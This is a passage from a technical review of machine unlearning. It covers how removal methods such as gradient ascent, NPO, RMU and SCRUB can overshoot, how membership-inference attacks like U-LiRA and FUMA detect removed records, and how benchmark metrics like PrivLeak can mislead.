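Suppression made the knowledge 20 times as hard to restore as filtering alone did, and this advantage grew with model size, from a factor of 3 in the smallest model. It also far overshot on the medical text. Filtering lowered the typical probability of the next token in a PubMed paper by a factor of about 1.2, and DETER lowered it by a factor of about 3,100. A model that had never been trained on medicine would not assign medical papers such low probabilities.

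DETER did moderate damage to retained knowledge. Compared with filtering alone, it lowered the typical probability of each token in the right answers by about 14% for biology questions and 12% for general ones, but its loss on general text hardly changed. RMU damaged biology knowledge more and added very little resistance.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested whether the overshooting was necessary. In one variant for a small model, gradient ascent stopped pushing a token down once its probability fell below that of a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary, much like stopping at 25% on a multiple-choice test. The version without this limit gave more resistance for the same damage to general text. The comparison comes from one fine-tuning run per setting, but it is direct evidence that going below chance can add some protection.

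The amount of protection is less clear. The 2.09 million tokens are only 0.01% of the model's original training data, or about 51 training steps, compared with two or three for filtering alone. An attacker who can train a model can run 51 steps. Nobody knows whether the ratio would keep growing in models large enough to be dangerous, or whether it would hold for pathogens as it does for medicine. Glarou and Jaggi also trained each model only once, so chance differences between training runs could account for part of the result.

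Removing less knowledge may also make a model safer. Lee, Han and Yun leave the dangerous knowledge in the model and train it to give dangerous answers only after a special token, which the company running the model never supplies. In 24 runs, they varied how many of the dangerous answers used in training were correct. Models that kept more dangerous knowledge tended to be better at refusing dangerous questions without also refusing harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.54. A model that has lost the whole field may be worse at recognising which questions to refuse. But this protection works only while the company controls the model, so it doesn't help once the parameters are public, which is the case DETER is meant for.

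### Choosing a margin

A developer can defend overshooting as a safety margin only after estimating where the removal should have stopped, how far past that point it went and what harm the excess did. Otherwise the overshoot is an error, though in the cautious direction. CUT's effect on introductory virology was an error of this kind, since Li and colleagues had wanted to keep that knowledge and wrote that the method "unlearns too much". They also describe how to reduce the harm from an intended margin by giving the public the model with the knowledge removed and letting approved virologists and security researchers use the original.

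The developer also has to check that the extra removal improves safety. Glarou and Jaggi report a case where it did not. Training software keeps running averages of past updates to decide the size and direction of the next one. In their main experiments, ordinary training and suppression each had their own averages. When they made the two share one set in a small model, the loss on PubMed papers rose by 10.99, compared with 0.47 with separate averages. Anyone judging by that number alone would have chosen the shared version. But restoring the knowledge with shared averages took 1.62 times as many tokens as after filtering alone, compared with 1.66 times with separate averages, so the much deeper removal was no harder to undo. Sharing the averages also raised the loss on biology papers, whose content the model was supposed to retain, by 25.60 instead of 0.57.

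## How over-removal reveals what was removed

When the target is a private record, overshooting can defeat the purpose of the removal. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient whose record was used to train a medical model. Anyone who can tell that the model trained on her record can connect her with a disease, so the removal has to hide that her record was used as well as what it contained.

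An outsider could compare the model's loss on her record with its losses on records of similar patients that the model never saw. Suppose those losses all lie between 2 and 3. Only a loss in the same range on her record would reveal nothing. A loss of 0.5 suggests that the model trained on it. A loss of 9 suggests the same, because ordinary training rarely leaves a model exceptionally bad at one normal-looking record. Unlearning can do that, and a developer has no reason to unlearn a record that the model never saw. Unlike the low loss, the high loss also reveals that someone wanted the record removed.

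To identify what was removed, an outsider needs only some comparable records and the unlearned model's loss on them, not the original model or a retrained one. The problem is less serious for capability removal. A developer who removes knowledge of pathogens will often announce it, so finding that the model is unusually bad at predicting virology papers reveals little that isn't already public.

### The Streisand effect and SCRUB's rewind

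Golatkar and colleagues noticed this problem in their image classifiers and called it the Streisand effect. They looked at the entropy of each prediction, which measures how evenly the network spreads its probability across the classes. With ten classes, entropy is zero if one class gets all the probability and reaches its maximum of about 2.3 if each class gets 10%. The original network's predictions had very low entropy on the forget images, as they did on everything it had trained on. Retrained networks' predictions had higher entropy on those images.

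One of the simpler removal methods trained the network further with random labels on the images it was meant to forget. Afterwards, the network's output entropy was close to the maximum for nearly all of them. A network that had never seen these images would not respond like that, so they stood out as a group. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that the method may reveal more about the images than the original network did. They based this on plots of the entropy and didn't measure how well an attacker could exploit it.

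A later experiment did measure it. Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning*, proposed a method called SCRUB, which trains a copy of the network to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on the retain set. SCRUB tries to make the error on the forget set as high as possible. That is useful if the forget set consists of wrong or biased labels that the network should never repeat, but it is risky for private data. For private data, the researchers added a procedure called rewinding:

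1. Collect a validation set that resembles the forget set but played no part in training. If the forget set contains only pictures of dogs, the validation set should too.
2. Run SCRUB and save a copy of the network after every pass.
3. Measure the final network's error on the validation set.
4. Go back to the saved copy whose error on the forget set is closest to that figure.

The network can get validation pictures right only by generalising from other pictures. The developer can therefore use its error rate on them to estimate, without retraining, how often a network that had never seen the forget set would get the pictures in that set wrong.

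Kurmanji and colleagues tested this by removing 100 images of one class from a CIFAR-10 classifier. They trained a simple attacker to tell these images from unseen ones by their losses. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 65.3% of the time on the original network and 78.0% after SCRUB, so the removal had made the images easier to pick out. Rewinding lowered the figure to 58.7%, fairly close to the 54.0% for retrained networks. These are averages over three runs, and their standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points are small compared with the rise after SCRUB.

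Rewinding changed the result in only one of the four settings in that comparison. In two of the others, the forget set was an entire class. Even a retrained network misclassifies all of that class, so unlearning can hardly overshoot on error rate. The risk is greater when the developer removes only a few images of a class.

Rewinding has two weaknesses. If SCRUB has also damaged the network's ability to recognise unseen pictures of the class, the final validation error will be too high a target. Rewinding matches only the average error, so the network's error may still be far too low on some forget images and far too high on others.

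### Measuring exposure in both directions

MUSE, the benchmark with the BBC articles, includes a score for this kind of exposure, based on a standard measure called AUC ("area under the curve"). If an attacker gives higher scores to texts that the model predicts less well, the AUC is the probability that a random text from the forget set scores higher than a random text from the holdout set, with ties counting as half.

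An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't help tell the two sets apart. Near 0, the model almost always predicts the forget text better than the other set, as one would expect if it still remembers the forget set, while an AUC near 1 means it almost always predicts the forget text worse. An AUC of 0.02 is just as useful to an attacker as one of 0.98, because the attacker can reverse their guesses.

For the score itself, Lee and colleagues used Min-K% Prob, which considers only the tokens in a text that the model found least likely. A text from the training data tends to contain few tokens that the model finds very unlikely. They then compared the unlearned model with a retrained one:

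PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

A PrivLeak of zero means the forget set stands out no more than it does in the retrained model. Negative values mean undershooting and positive values mean overshooting. On the news articles, the retrained model's AUC was 0.47, so the unlearned model's AUC is 0.47 × (1 + PrivLeak). A PrivLeak of +108% gives 0.47 × 2.08 = 0.98, and −99.8% gives 0.47 × 0.002, or almost zero. PrivLeak can range here from −100% to (1 − 0.47) / 0.47, or about +113%.

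MUSE also measures verbatim recall. The researchers gave the model the opening of an article from the forget set and scored its continuation from 0 to 100 by how much of the original wording it reproduced in the right order. Even the retrained model scored 20.8, since any two news articles share some words.

Results on the news articles for seven of the eight methods, with the AUC worked out from PrivLeak:

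| Model | Verbatim recall | PrivLeak (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4 | −99.8 | 0.00 |
| Retrained | 20.8 | 0.0 | 0.47 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | +5.2 | 0.49 |
| Gradient ascent with retain-set training | 4.9 | +108.1 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent with KL term | 27.4 | −96.1 | 0.02 |
| NPO | 0.0 | +24.4 | 0.58 |
| NPO with retain-set training | 1.2 | +105.8 | 0.97 |
| NPO with KL term | 26.9 | −95.8 | 0.02 |
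| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | +109.6 | 0.99 |

Gradient ascent with retain-set training reduced recall too far and revealed which articles had been removed. Its score of 4.9 is far below the retrained model's 20.8, which would be an excellent result if low recall were the only goal. However, an attacker shown one removed article and one unseen article can identify the removed one about 98% of the time by picking whichever the model predicts worse. With the original model, picking whichever it predicts better works about as well. The KL term kept recall much closer to the retrained model's, but left the articles nearly as recognisable as they were before unlearning.

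The last row shows that recall can mislead even when it matches the retrained model's. Who's Harry Potter trains a second copy of the model further on the forget set, then makes the original less likely to produce the words that the second copy favours. Its recall of 19.7 is statistically indistinguishable from the retrained model's 20.8, yet its AUC is as extreme as any in the table. Lee and colleagues label this result as under-unlearning, which contradicts their own sign convention. A missing minus sign can't explain the contradiction, because PrivLeak cannot go below −100%, so the label is almost certainly wrong.

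The most revealing result is the one for plain gradient ascent. Its PrivLeak of +5.2% is the closest to zero of any method, so it must be the single algorithm that the paper's abstract exempts from severe privacy leakage. But the model scored zero on everything else MUSE measured, including questions about articles it was supposed to keep. It had most likely collapsed so completely that it predicted removed and unseen articles equally badly. If a model gives every text the same score, its AUC is exactly 0.5, which here would be a PrivLeak of +6.4%, very close to the observed figure. An outsider could see that this model was broken but not which articles the developer had tried to remove. A PrivLeak near zero is therefore good news only if the model still works. (The paper's prose puts the AUC of plain gradient ascent above 0.7, which is inconsistent with its table. It may mean the version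 with retain-set training.)

The results on the Harry Potter books are harder to interpret because Lee and colleagues don't give the retrained model's AUC. That AUC can be at most about 0.64, since Who's Harry Potter has a PrivLeak of +56.5% on these books and no AUC can exceed 1. Plain gradient ascent and NPO scored −25.0% and −24.3%, which the paper labels as under-unlearning, yet neither model could reproduce any of the text or answer any of the questions.

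If the retrained AUC is close to 0.64, both models have an AUC of about 0.48, roughly what one would expect from collapsed models, and the puzzle is resolved. They fall below the baseline only because the baseline is well above 0.5, which could happen if the holdout passages were slightly easier to predict than the forget passages for reasons unrelated to training. In that case, the benchmark has scored two collapsed models as having forgotten too little.

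### Attacks on individual examples

An AUC for a whole forget set can also look normal when the individual records do not. Suppose the set contains two photos. Networks that never saw them give the right label a probability of 95% for the first, which is easy to classify, and 45% for the second. After unlearning, the network gives 70% for both. The average is 70% in either case, so comparing averages reveals no problem. But an attacker who knows what is normal for each photo will notice that the removal overshot on the first, where 70% is much too low, and undershot on the second, where it is much too high.

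*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack of this kind, called U-LiRA. Like the judge in the unlearning competition, the attacker takes one example at a time and compares models that unlearned it with models that never saw it, using their confidence in the right answer. The attacker trains both groups, fits a bell curve to each group's confidence values and checks which curve better fits a new model's confidence.

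The researchers trained 256 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and made each one forget 40 different sets of 200 images, which produced 10,240 unlearned networks. Before unlearning, U-LiRA and a conventional attack that uses the same rule for every image were both right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with the two strongest methods, including SCRUB, the conventional attack's accuracy fell below 55%, close to guessing. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the conventional attack's.

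After unlearning, exposure fell for most of the forget images, but every method tested increased it for some. An increase alone doesn't show whether a method removed too much or too little. But if the network had hardly memorised an image, any large change is likely to overshoot.

An experiment with a language model shows the change from undershooting to overshooting within a single run. Hayes and colleagues trained Google's PaLM 2 on ordinary prompts and responses, together with 100 strings of random characters, 100 pieces of private information such as a person's salary, and 100 false statements. They then had the model unlearn one of the three groups of 100. The random strings were hardest to detect after two passes of unlearning. From the third pass they became easier to detect, and by the tenth they were as easy to detect as before unlearning began. Hayes and colleagues attribute this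 to over-unlearning, which can make a string identifiable by its extremely high loss. The private information and the false statements became slightly harder to detect with each pass, but U-LiRA was still at least 80% accurate. Stopping after two passes, which was best for the random strings, would have been far too early for the other two groups.

Stopping separately for each record did not solve the problem when the researchers tried it on the random strings. They left a string out of further unlearning once the model assigned it no higher a probability than models never trained on it did, and ended the run when more than half of the strings had reached that point. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. Many strings kept becoming less likely after they were left out, probably because the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string.

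Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that even U-LiRA underestimates the problem if it is tried only on random examples, because models barely memorise most examples. Their attack, RULI, concentrates on the images that the network memorised most. After SCRUB, RULI's AUC was 52% on random CIFAR-10 images and 73.5% on the highly memorised images in a forget set that also contained barely memorised ones.

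That result probably reflects undershooting. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that when a method averages its updates over a mixed batch, they become too weak to remove the most memorised images. They compare removed images with unseen ones, not with the same images before unlearning, so the result doesn't show that exposure rose. But it is good evidence that an average can hide a serious failure. When SCRUB and a version of gradient ascent unlearned the same kind of mixed forget set, their accuracy on it differed from a retrained network's by 7.5 and 7.75 points respectively. With a cut-off that wrongly flagged only 1% of unseen images, RULI identified 8.5% of the highly memorised images after SCRUB and 22.8% after gradient ascent.

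RULI also separates two questions that U-LiRA combines. U-LiRA compares an unlearned model with models that neither saw the example nor went through unlearning. But unlearning can change how a model responds to examples it never saw. An outsider who has only the unlearned model needs to know whether a removed example looks different from an unseen one in that same model.

Naderloui and colleagues used SCRUB to remove random images from a larger image model. 77% of the time, they could distinguish the unlearned model's response to a removed image from the response of a model that had never seen it. But they could tell removed images from unseen ones in the unlearned model only 57% of the time. Much of the model's departure from normal therefore didn't help an outsider identify the removed images. Gradient ascent on the BBC articles is probably an extreme case, since the model was far from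 normal on everything and the removed articles didn't stand out.

### Exposure of records that stay in the model

Removing one person's data can also make other people's data easier to detect. Hayes and colleagues ran U-LiRA on retained images before and after unlearning. Exposure increased for over half of these images with SCRUB and with a method that also prunes the network's parameters, and for nearly 70% with NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retained data.

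A likely cause is the extra training on the retained records, which makes the network fit them more closely and makes its confidence in them more unusual. Hayes and colleagues suggest adding noise to this training, as in differential privacy, which would limit how much the network learns from any one record.

Some of the increase in exposure might happen even with perfect removal. Hayes and colleagues describe earlier work on a "privacy onion effect", in which protecting the most exposed records makes others more exposed. Retraining without a record could have the same effect on the records that remain. An increase in exposure after unlearning therefore counts as overshooting only if it exceeds what retraining would cause, and comparing the same model before and after unlearning can't show whether it does.

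An attacker could exploit this effect. *Towards Benchmarking Privacy Vulnerabilities in Selective Forgetting with Large Language Models* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker ranks the training records by how exposed they are and requests the removal of the most exposed ones to make the remaining records easier to detect. The paper also points out that someone who has both the original and the unlearned model can learn about the removed records by comparing the two. The size of these risks in practice is hard to judge because, according to Qian and colleagues, researchers tend to test each new attack under conditions that suit it.

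Unlearning can also erase information about records that were meant to be kept. Naderloui and colleagues tested highly memorised CIFAR-10 images that the network was supposed to retain. A retrained network classified 96.2% of them correctly, compared with 70.1% after SCRUB and 45.1% after the pruning method, so the network had lost much of what it had memorised about these images. SCRUB's accuracy over all the retained images was still 97.6%, so the usual average gave little sign of the loss.

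### Does membership inference work on language models?

All of this evidence depends on membership inference, and there are good reasons to doubt that method on language models. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning*, acknowledge that it is hard to tell which texts a language model trained on. The task is also unusually easy with the models in these experiments. Lee and colleagues trained theirs on the BBC articles five times, and the original model's AUC was almost exactly zero. A commercial model may have trained on a text only once among trillions of tokens, so an attacker might detect nothing even without unlearning.

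The comparison can also be confounded if the forget texts are older than the holdout texts or about different subjects, because an attack may then separate them without detecting anything about training. Lee and colleagues guarded against this by dividing the BBC articles at random, and the retrained model's AUC of 0.47 suggests that it worked. PrivLeak also measures each model against the retrained one, which removes some of the distortion when the two sets differ, though the Harry Potter results suggest that some remains.

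The first objection is much weaker against overshooting than against undershooting. To detect undershooting, an attack has to find a trace left by training, which may be very faint. Overshooting creates a new trace, which can be large even if the old one was not. For example, Wei and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on 50,000 emails from the energy company Enron and used gradient ascent to remove 500 of them. They also report PrivLeak, but they compute AUC in the opposite direction, so negative values in their results mean overshooting.

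PrivLeak for randomly chosen emails, as a fraction, with negative values meaning overshooting:

| Attack | Before unlearning | After gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | +0.060 | −0.562 |
| Min-K% Prob | +0.076 | −0.625 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | +0.034 | −0.014 |

The loss attack could barely detect the emails before unlearning, but gradient ascent made them much easier to detect. Assuming the retrained model's AUC was about 0.5, the original model's was about 0.53, and gradient ascent lowered it to about 0.22. An attacker who reversed their guesses would then pick the removed email from a pair 78% of the time.

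The third attack detected almost none of this. It divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, which normally helps correct for repetitive texts. Perhaps the sizes of the emails varied so much that they hid the differences in loss. Someone who used only this attack would have concluded that the removal had gone well. A failed attack is weak evidence of privacy, particularly if nobody has shown that the attack can detect overshooting.

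The direction of the error also depends on the model and on the records. Gradient ascent undershot on the same kind of emails with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. The loss attack gave +0.190 before unlearning and +0.089 after. Wei and colleagues also tested emails containing the rarest telephone area codes, since models tend to memorise unusual records more strongly. When they trained Llama-2 to predict random words on the forget set, Min-K% Prob gave −0.123 for randomly chosen emails but +0.012 for those with rare area codes. They recommend testing several groups of records and reporting the largest PrivLeak in either direction, which takes little extra work and catches some failures that an average would hide.

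The stronger attacks require so much computation that they are hard to carry out. The PaLM 2 experiment required 2,400 unlearned models, even though the researchers removed only 100 short examples at a time. Naderloui and colleagues think that attacks on individual records may be impractical for production-scale language models, and they tested their own attacks only on small models. Hayes and colleagues accept that few real attackers could do what U-LiRA requires, but argue that a privacy test should assume a strong attacker because privacy is about the worst case.

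Far more people can carry out the simpler attacks. Anyone who downloads a model can compute its loss on a text and on a few hundred similar ones. If a company offers only a chatbot and doesn't reveal the probabilities behind its answers, an outsider has to look for signs of the removal in what the chatbot writes.

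## Traces in text, activations and gradients

An outsider may want to know whether a particular record was in a model's training data, whether the model has been through unlearning, and what the developer removed. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that a model can stop showing any sign that it trained on a record, while someone with copies of the model from before and after unlearning can still see that the developer deleted that record. An outsider might also recognise that a model has been through unlearning without knowing what the developer removed.

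What an observer can find out depends on their access. Anyone who downloads a model can compute its losses, activations and gradients. The gradients measure how strongly the loss responds to a small change in each parameter. The developer also has the original model, and so does everyone else if the developer published it.

### Recognising an unlearned model

Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, tested whether a model's responses reveal that it has been through unlearning. They took four chat models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and used RMU or NPO to remove the dangerous knowledge that WMDP covers. They gave the original and unlearned versions the same prompts, then trained small neural networks to tell which version had produced a response, one using the text and another using the activations just before the model converts them into word probabilities.

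Unlearned models are easy to detect with prompts about the removed knowledge, because they often respond incoherently. The harder test used unrelated prompts from MMLU and from UltraChat, a collection of general chatbot conversations. For example, the researchers asked Yi-34B which of several options were spatial clustering algorithms. The original model and the RMU version both answered correctly and gave a sensible explanation, so a human reader would have had little basis for telling them apart.

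How often the text classifier correctly told RMU models from the originals (%), where guessing would score 50:

| Model | WMDP prompts | MMLU prompts | UltraChat prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 93.2 | 78.9 | 67.6 |
| Yi-34B | 94.4 | 95.8 | 87.5 |

On MMLU prompts, the text classifier scored 76.9% for Qwen2.5-14B and 53.7% for Zephyr-7B. Chen and colleagues conclude that unlearning is easier to detect in larger models. Detection was easiest for the largest model and hardest for the smallest, but it was slightly harder for the 14-billion-parameter model than for the 8-billion one. The four models also come from different developers, so something other than size could explain the pattern.

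RMU was much easier to detect from activations than from text. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports accuracies generally above 90% on unrelated prompts, even for Zephyr. NPO was easy to detect from text alone. For Zephyr, the classifier was right 99–100% of the time on every kind of prompt, probably because NPO had damaged the model's writing in general, which is an ordinary kind of overshooting.

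An outsider can improve on the classifier's 79% accuracy per response by sending many prompts and taking a majority vote of the classifier's results. If the classifier were equally accurate on both versions and its errors were independent, a vote over 25 responses would be right more than 99% of the time. The errors probably aren't independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

The classifier also depends on its training prompts, half of which came from WMDP and half from MMLU. When the researchers trained it on WMDP prompts alone, its accuracy for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU prompts fell from 78.9% to 51.8%, close to chance. Someone unaware of what the developer had removed would not know to include questions about pathogens and hacking. They would also need responses from both versions of the same model, or from a similar pair. Classifiers trained on the other three models worked fairly well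 on models that were not in their training data, but the one trained on LLaMA transferred poorly.

Telling an unlearned model from its original also doesn't show that unlearning caused the difference, since any further training might change the responses. Gulati and Wunder describe two controls for this problem, in experiments where the forget set was part of a small extra round of training. They repeat that round on the same data with different random choices, which shows how much a model varies without any deletion. They also update the model on 200 new records to imitate routine maintenance. A classifier that also flagged these models would be detecting change in general.

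### How the activations shift

To find out where the trace lies, Chen and colleagues collected activations from both versions into a large matrix, subtracted the average, and applied singular value decomposition. This standard technique finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. With v₁ as the leading direction, each set of activations becomes a single number:

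score = (activations − average activations) · v₁

If unlearning had no effect on the activations, the scores would have the same distribution before and after it. After NPO, the scores in Yi-34B's final layer had clearly shifted, even on prompts unrelated to the removed knowledge. After RMU, the final-layer scores overlapped with those from before unlearning, but scores in earlier layers had shifted, around layers 13 to 15 in Yi-34B and around layer 7 in Zephyr. One would expect the clearest trace in those early layers because RMU directly modifies their parameters.

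The classifier may be detecting RMU from the final activations by learning how several directions vary together, since a difference can appear there even when it is invisible along any single direction. The researchers also mapped Zephyr's final activations, and the two versions formed separate groups. However, the mapping procedure had access to the labels, so the classifier's accuracy on new prompts is stronger evidence.

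### Finding the removed question

An outsider who knows that a model has been through unlearning may look for what it lost. *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* reports that simple statistics of a model's output, such as entropy, can identify prompts from the forget set with more than 70% accuracy. However, distinguishing a question about pathogens from a general knowledge question is fairly easy, and much easier than finding the one fact that a developer removed about a person.

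*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (Deepak, Mou and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind, called FUMA. The team produced 258 unlearned versions of LLaMA-2 7B, aiming to remove a single question-answer pair from all but 30 of them. Some pairs concerned TOFU's invented authors, introduced to the model in an extra round of training, and others concerned real celebrities covered in its original training. For each of the 101 models in the main test, an attacker received five questions and had to pick the one whose answer the developer had removed. The other four questions could be about anyone in the dataset in the easier version, but were about the same person in the harder one.

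How often each attack picked the removed question (%):

| Attack | Questions about anyone | Questions about the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4 reads the model's answers | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Highest loss on the question | 19.8 | 14.8 |
| Loss over several sampled answers | 22.7 | 20.7 |
| Largest gradient | 40.5 | 34.6 |
| Gradient in the adapter relative to the rest | 99.0 | 99.0 |

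With 101 models, the standard error of a guesser's score is about 4 points, so none of the attacks that used only text or loss did clearly better than guessing. The largest gradient did help identify the right question. The last attack rarely failed, even when Deepak and colleagues gave it 1,000 questions to choose from. They also tried it on the 30 celebrity models without a short list. It first picked the three most suspicious celebrities out of 200, then ranked the questions about those three. It found the right question among 2,878 in 90% of cases.

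That attack depends heavily on the form in which the developer releases the model. To save memory, the researchers trained only a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters, and kept the original ones fixed. The attacker divides the size of the gradient in the adapter by its size elsewhere, so the attacker has to know which parameters belong to the adapter. A developer can merge an adapter into the main parameters before publishing the model, which would make this ratio unavailable. An attacker who also had the original parameters could subtract them from the published ones to recover the change the adapter made.

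In the easier version, an attack using gradients from the parameters outside the adapter identified the removed question 32.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% using gradients from the adapter alone. Deepak and colleagues found that a larger adapter was no harder to attack and suggest that their results extend to models in which unlearning adjusts every parameter. They didn't test this, and a success rate of 30–40% seems a safer guess for such models than 99%.

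The other unusual assumption is the amount of training. Each model made 600 passes over its one pair, compared with at most ten over the forget set in MUSE. Deepak and colleagues chose 600 because models trained for less time often still gave the right answer. Longer training made the trace stronger, as did removing more pairs about the same person. They also used the same method for all of these models, gradient ascent combined with training on retained data, so the 99% is weak evidence about NPO or RMU.

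### Why loss can miss a trace

Questions vary widely in how predictable they are. Suppose unlearning raises the loss on an easy question from 1.0 to 1.8, while the loss on a harder question about the same author stays at 2.5. An attacker who picks the question with the higher loss will choose the wrong one. An attacker who also has the original model can instead look for the biggest increase in loss, which in FUMA raised the success rate from 19.8% to 49.3%.

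Deepak and colleagues think that gradients work for a similar reason. Unlearning creates a local "bump" in the loss around the removed question, and the gradient reflects how steep the bump is, however high or low the loss itself is. The curvature of the loss gave some support for this. It was about the same at the target questions as at the others before unlearning, and 0.24 standard deviations higher afterwards. That difference is too small to explain an attack that is right 99% of the time, so the visible adapter must account for much of the attack's success.

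Cohen, Nemcovesky and Mendelson (2025), in *REMIND*, found a trace that can be detected from losses alone. They replaced some of the words in a text with similar ones, measured the model's loss on 15 such variants and trained a classifier on the pattern. The loss varied less between variants of removed texts than between variants of other texts, so the loss surface around the removed material was flatter. This flatness and the bump can both be real, because REMIND changes the words of the text, whereas the gradient attacks measure sensitivity to changes in the model's parameters. FUMA also removed single pairs, while Cohen and colleagues tested models that had lost large collections of text.

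Across all experiments, REMIND separated removed texts from the rest with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.49 for loss alone. It scored best on WMDP, where the removed and retained texts cover different subjects, so the classifier might partly be detecting the subject. On MUSE's BBC articles, which are split into sets at random, the AUC was 0.71 or 0.83 depending on the classifier. On the Harry Potter books it was below 0.6. The classifier was also trained on texts already labelled as removed, retained or unseen, and an outsider would rarely have those labels.

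Imperfect tests are much less useful for finding individual records than for recognising an unlearned model, because extra prompts can't turn a rare event into a common one. Gulati and Wunder make this point with a formula for precision, the share of flagged records that the developer really deleted. If π is the fraction of records deleted, t the share of those that the test catches and f the share of other records that it wrongly flags:

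precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

Suppose a test catches 90% of deleted records and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If there is one deleted record for every 100 others, precision is 0.9 / (0.9 + 10), or about 8%, so about eleven out of twelve flags would be wrong.

### A trace is not always overshooting

Some traces clearly come from overshooting, such as the general damage that made NPO models easy to recognise. Others appear in models from which too little was removed. In one FUMA example, a model was meant to forget that an invented author was born in Brussels. After 600 passes, it still answered that she was born in "the beautiful city of Brussels", and it switched to Montreal only at the next check, after 700. A model at the stage used in the main test could therefore carry a trace of the removal while retaining the fact.

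A correct removal could leave some of these traces too. In a FUMA test, the other four questions concern facts that the model is supposed to know. A model retrained without the fifth fact might also have a larger gradient on the question about it, because it never learned the answer. Similarly, Chen and colleagues compared unlearned models with the originals, but a retrained model would also differ from the original. To call an internal trace overshooting, an evaluator would need to show that it falls outside the range found in a population of retrained models, as Yong and colleagues did for image classifiers.

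Conversely, a model with normal outputs can still carry traces. PrivLeak is based on a model's predictions, so it can be close to zero even when the removed material can still be identified from the gradients. Per-example attacks that use the model's confidence have the same limitation. To rule out traces in a model with public parameters, an evaluator has to examine its activations and gradients as well.

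### When a trace matters

A trace alone can harm a private person, such as a patient whose record helped to train a medical model. The danger is greatest when anyone can download the model. The evidence is more reassuring for hosted chatbots. In FUMA, even GPT-4 could barely do better than chance at detecting the trace from the model's answers. But those models had lost one fact and still wrote plausible answers, so the result doesn't apply to a model that produces nonsense about the person.

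Chen and colleagues worry that recognising an unlearned model could encourage someone to try to restore the removed knowledge, but if the developer has announced that it removed weapons knowledge, that person already knows what was removed. An outsider learns more from the trace if the developer acted quietly, for instance after a copyright complaint. If a company handles deletion requests every week, an outsider who detects unlearning in its model learns nothing about any particular person.

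The person who asked for the deletion may want a trace, as evidence that the company complied. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, distinguish this evidence from a leak by who can observe it. The company has the models from before and after unlearning, so it can compute how much less probable each answer has become. If the drop is large for the records it was asked to delete but not for retained records, the company has some evidence that the unlearning affected the right data. An outsider with only the new model can't make that comparison. NPO and two other unlearning methods gave the company a clear signal in tests on TOFU while leaking little to outsiders, though all three damaged retained knowledge.

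Tiwary and colleagues also propose creating the signal where a method doesn't produce one, by training the model further until the tokens in each removed answer are, on average, about 400 times less probable than in the original model. This is probably deliberate overshooting, since a model that had never seen an answer would rarely make it so improbable. To hide the result from users, the system writes its replies with the original model and uses the unlearned one to reject drafts that contain removed material. The company could then show the person evidence of deletion while still running a model that contains their data.

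## Meaningless and invented answers

In *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024) used gradient ascent to make a chatbot forget a document about Isaac Newton, with a KL term to protect the rest of the model. After one pass, the model still answered correctly that Newton was born on Christmas Day 1642 in Woolsthorpe. After five passes, it produced an apology for not being able to know the birth details of historical figures. After ten, it output "Sorry" and then "Christmas" over and over.

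If the request covered only that document, the first answer was right, because a model retrained without it would still learn Newton's birthday from many other sources. If the request covered everything about Newton, the refusal might be acceptable. The last answer is wrong in either case, and the model gave it only because training continued.

### Why gradient ascent does not stop

Let p be the probability that the model gives to a text in the forget set. Gradient ascent tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

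gradient ascent loss = average of log p over the forget set

Lowering p from one in a hundred to one in a thousand reduces log p by 2.3, and so does lowering it from one in a trillion to one in ten trillion. Log p has no minimum, so nothing in the objective stops p from falling below the value a retrained model would give.

The push from gradient ascent also doesn't weaken as the model forgets. In a simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues analyse in their paper on NPO, the strength of the push on each example is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the answer it should forget. This factor rises from 0.01 when p is 99% to nearly 1 when p is close to zero, so gradient ascent pushes hardest on the examples that the model has already forgotten.

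Zhang and colleagues called the result "catastrophic collapse" and tracked it on TOFU's invented authors with Llama-2 7B. They measured forget quality as the p-value of a statistical test comparing the unlearned model's answers with a retrained model's, and counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. Because the comparison is with a retrained model, forgetting too much also lowers the score. When the model had to forget two authors, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell sharply. With 10 or 20 authors, it rose without reaching 0.05, then dropped to almost zero. The model's performance on everything else also collapsed.

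Zhang and colleagues found that the timing of the peak varied from case to case without a clear pattern, which makes it hard for a developer to stop there. Training on the retain set at the same time didn't remove the problem. *RA²* (2026) reports that gradient ascent produced meaningless output even on harmless test questions, with or without such training.

### How a model stops using the prompt

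A model's probabilities for the next token must add up to 1, so making an unrelated token more likely can make a forget text less likely. Raising the probability of the same token in every context lowers the probability of all the forget texts at once, which may be why collapsed models often repeat a single word. Consistent with this, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearners Can Lie* that models trained with gradient ascent and NPO put nearly all their probability for the first token of an answer on a few tokens, often rare or irrelevant ones.

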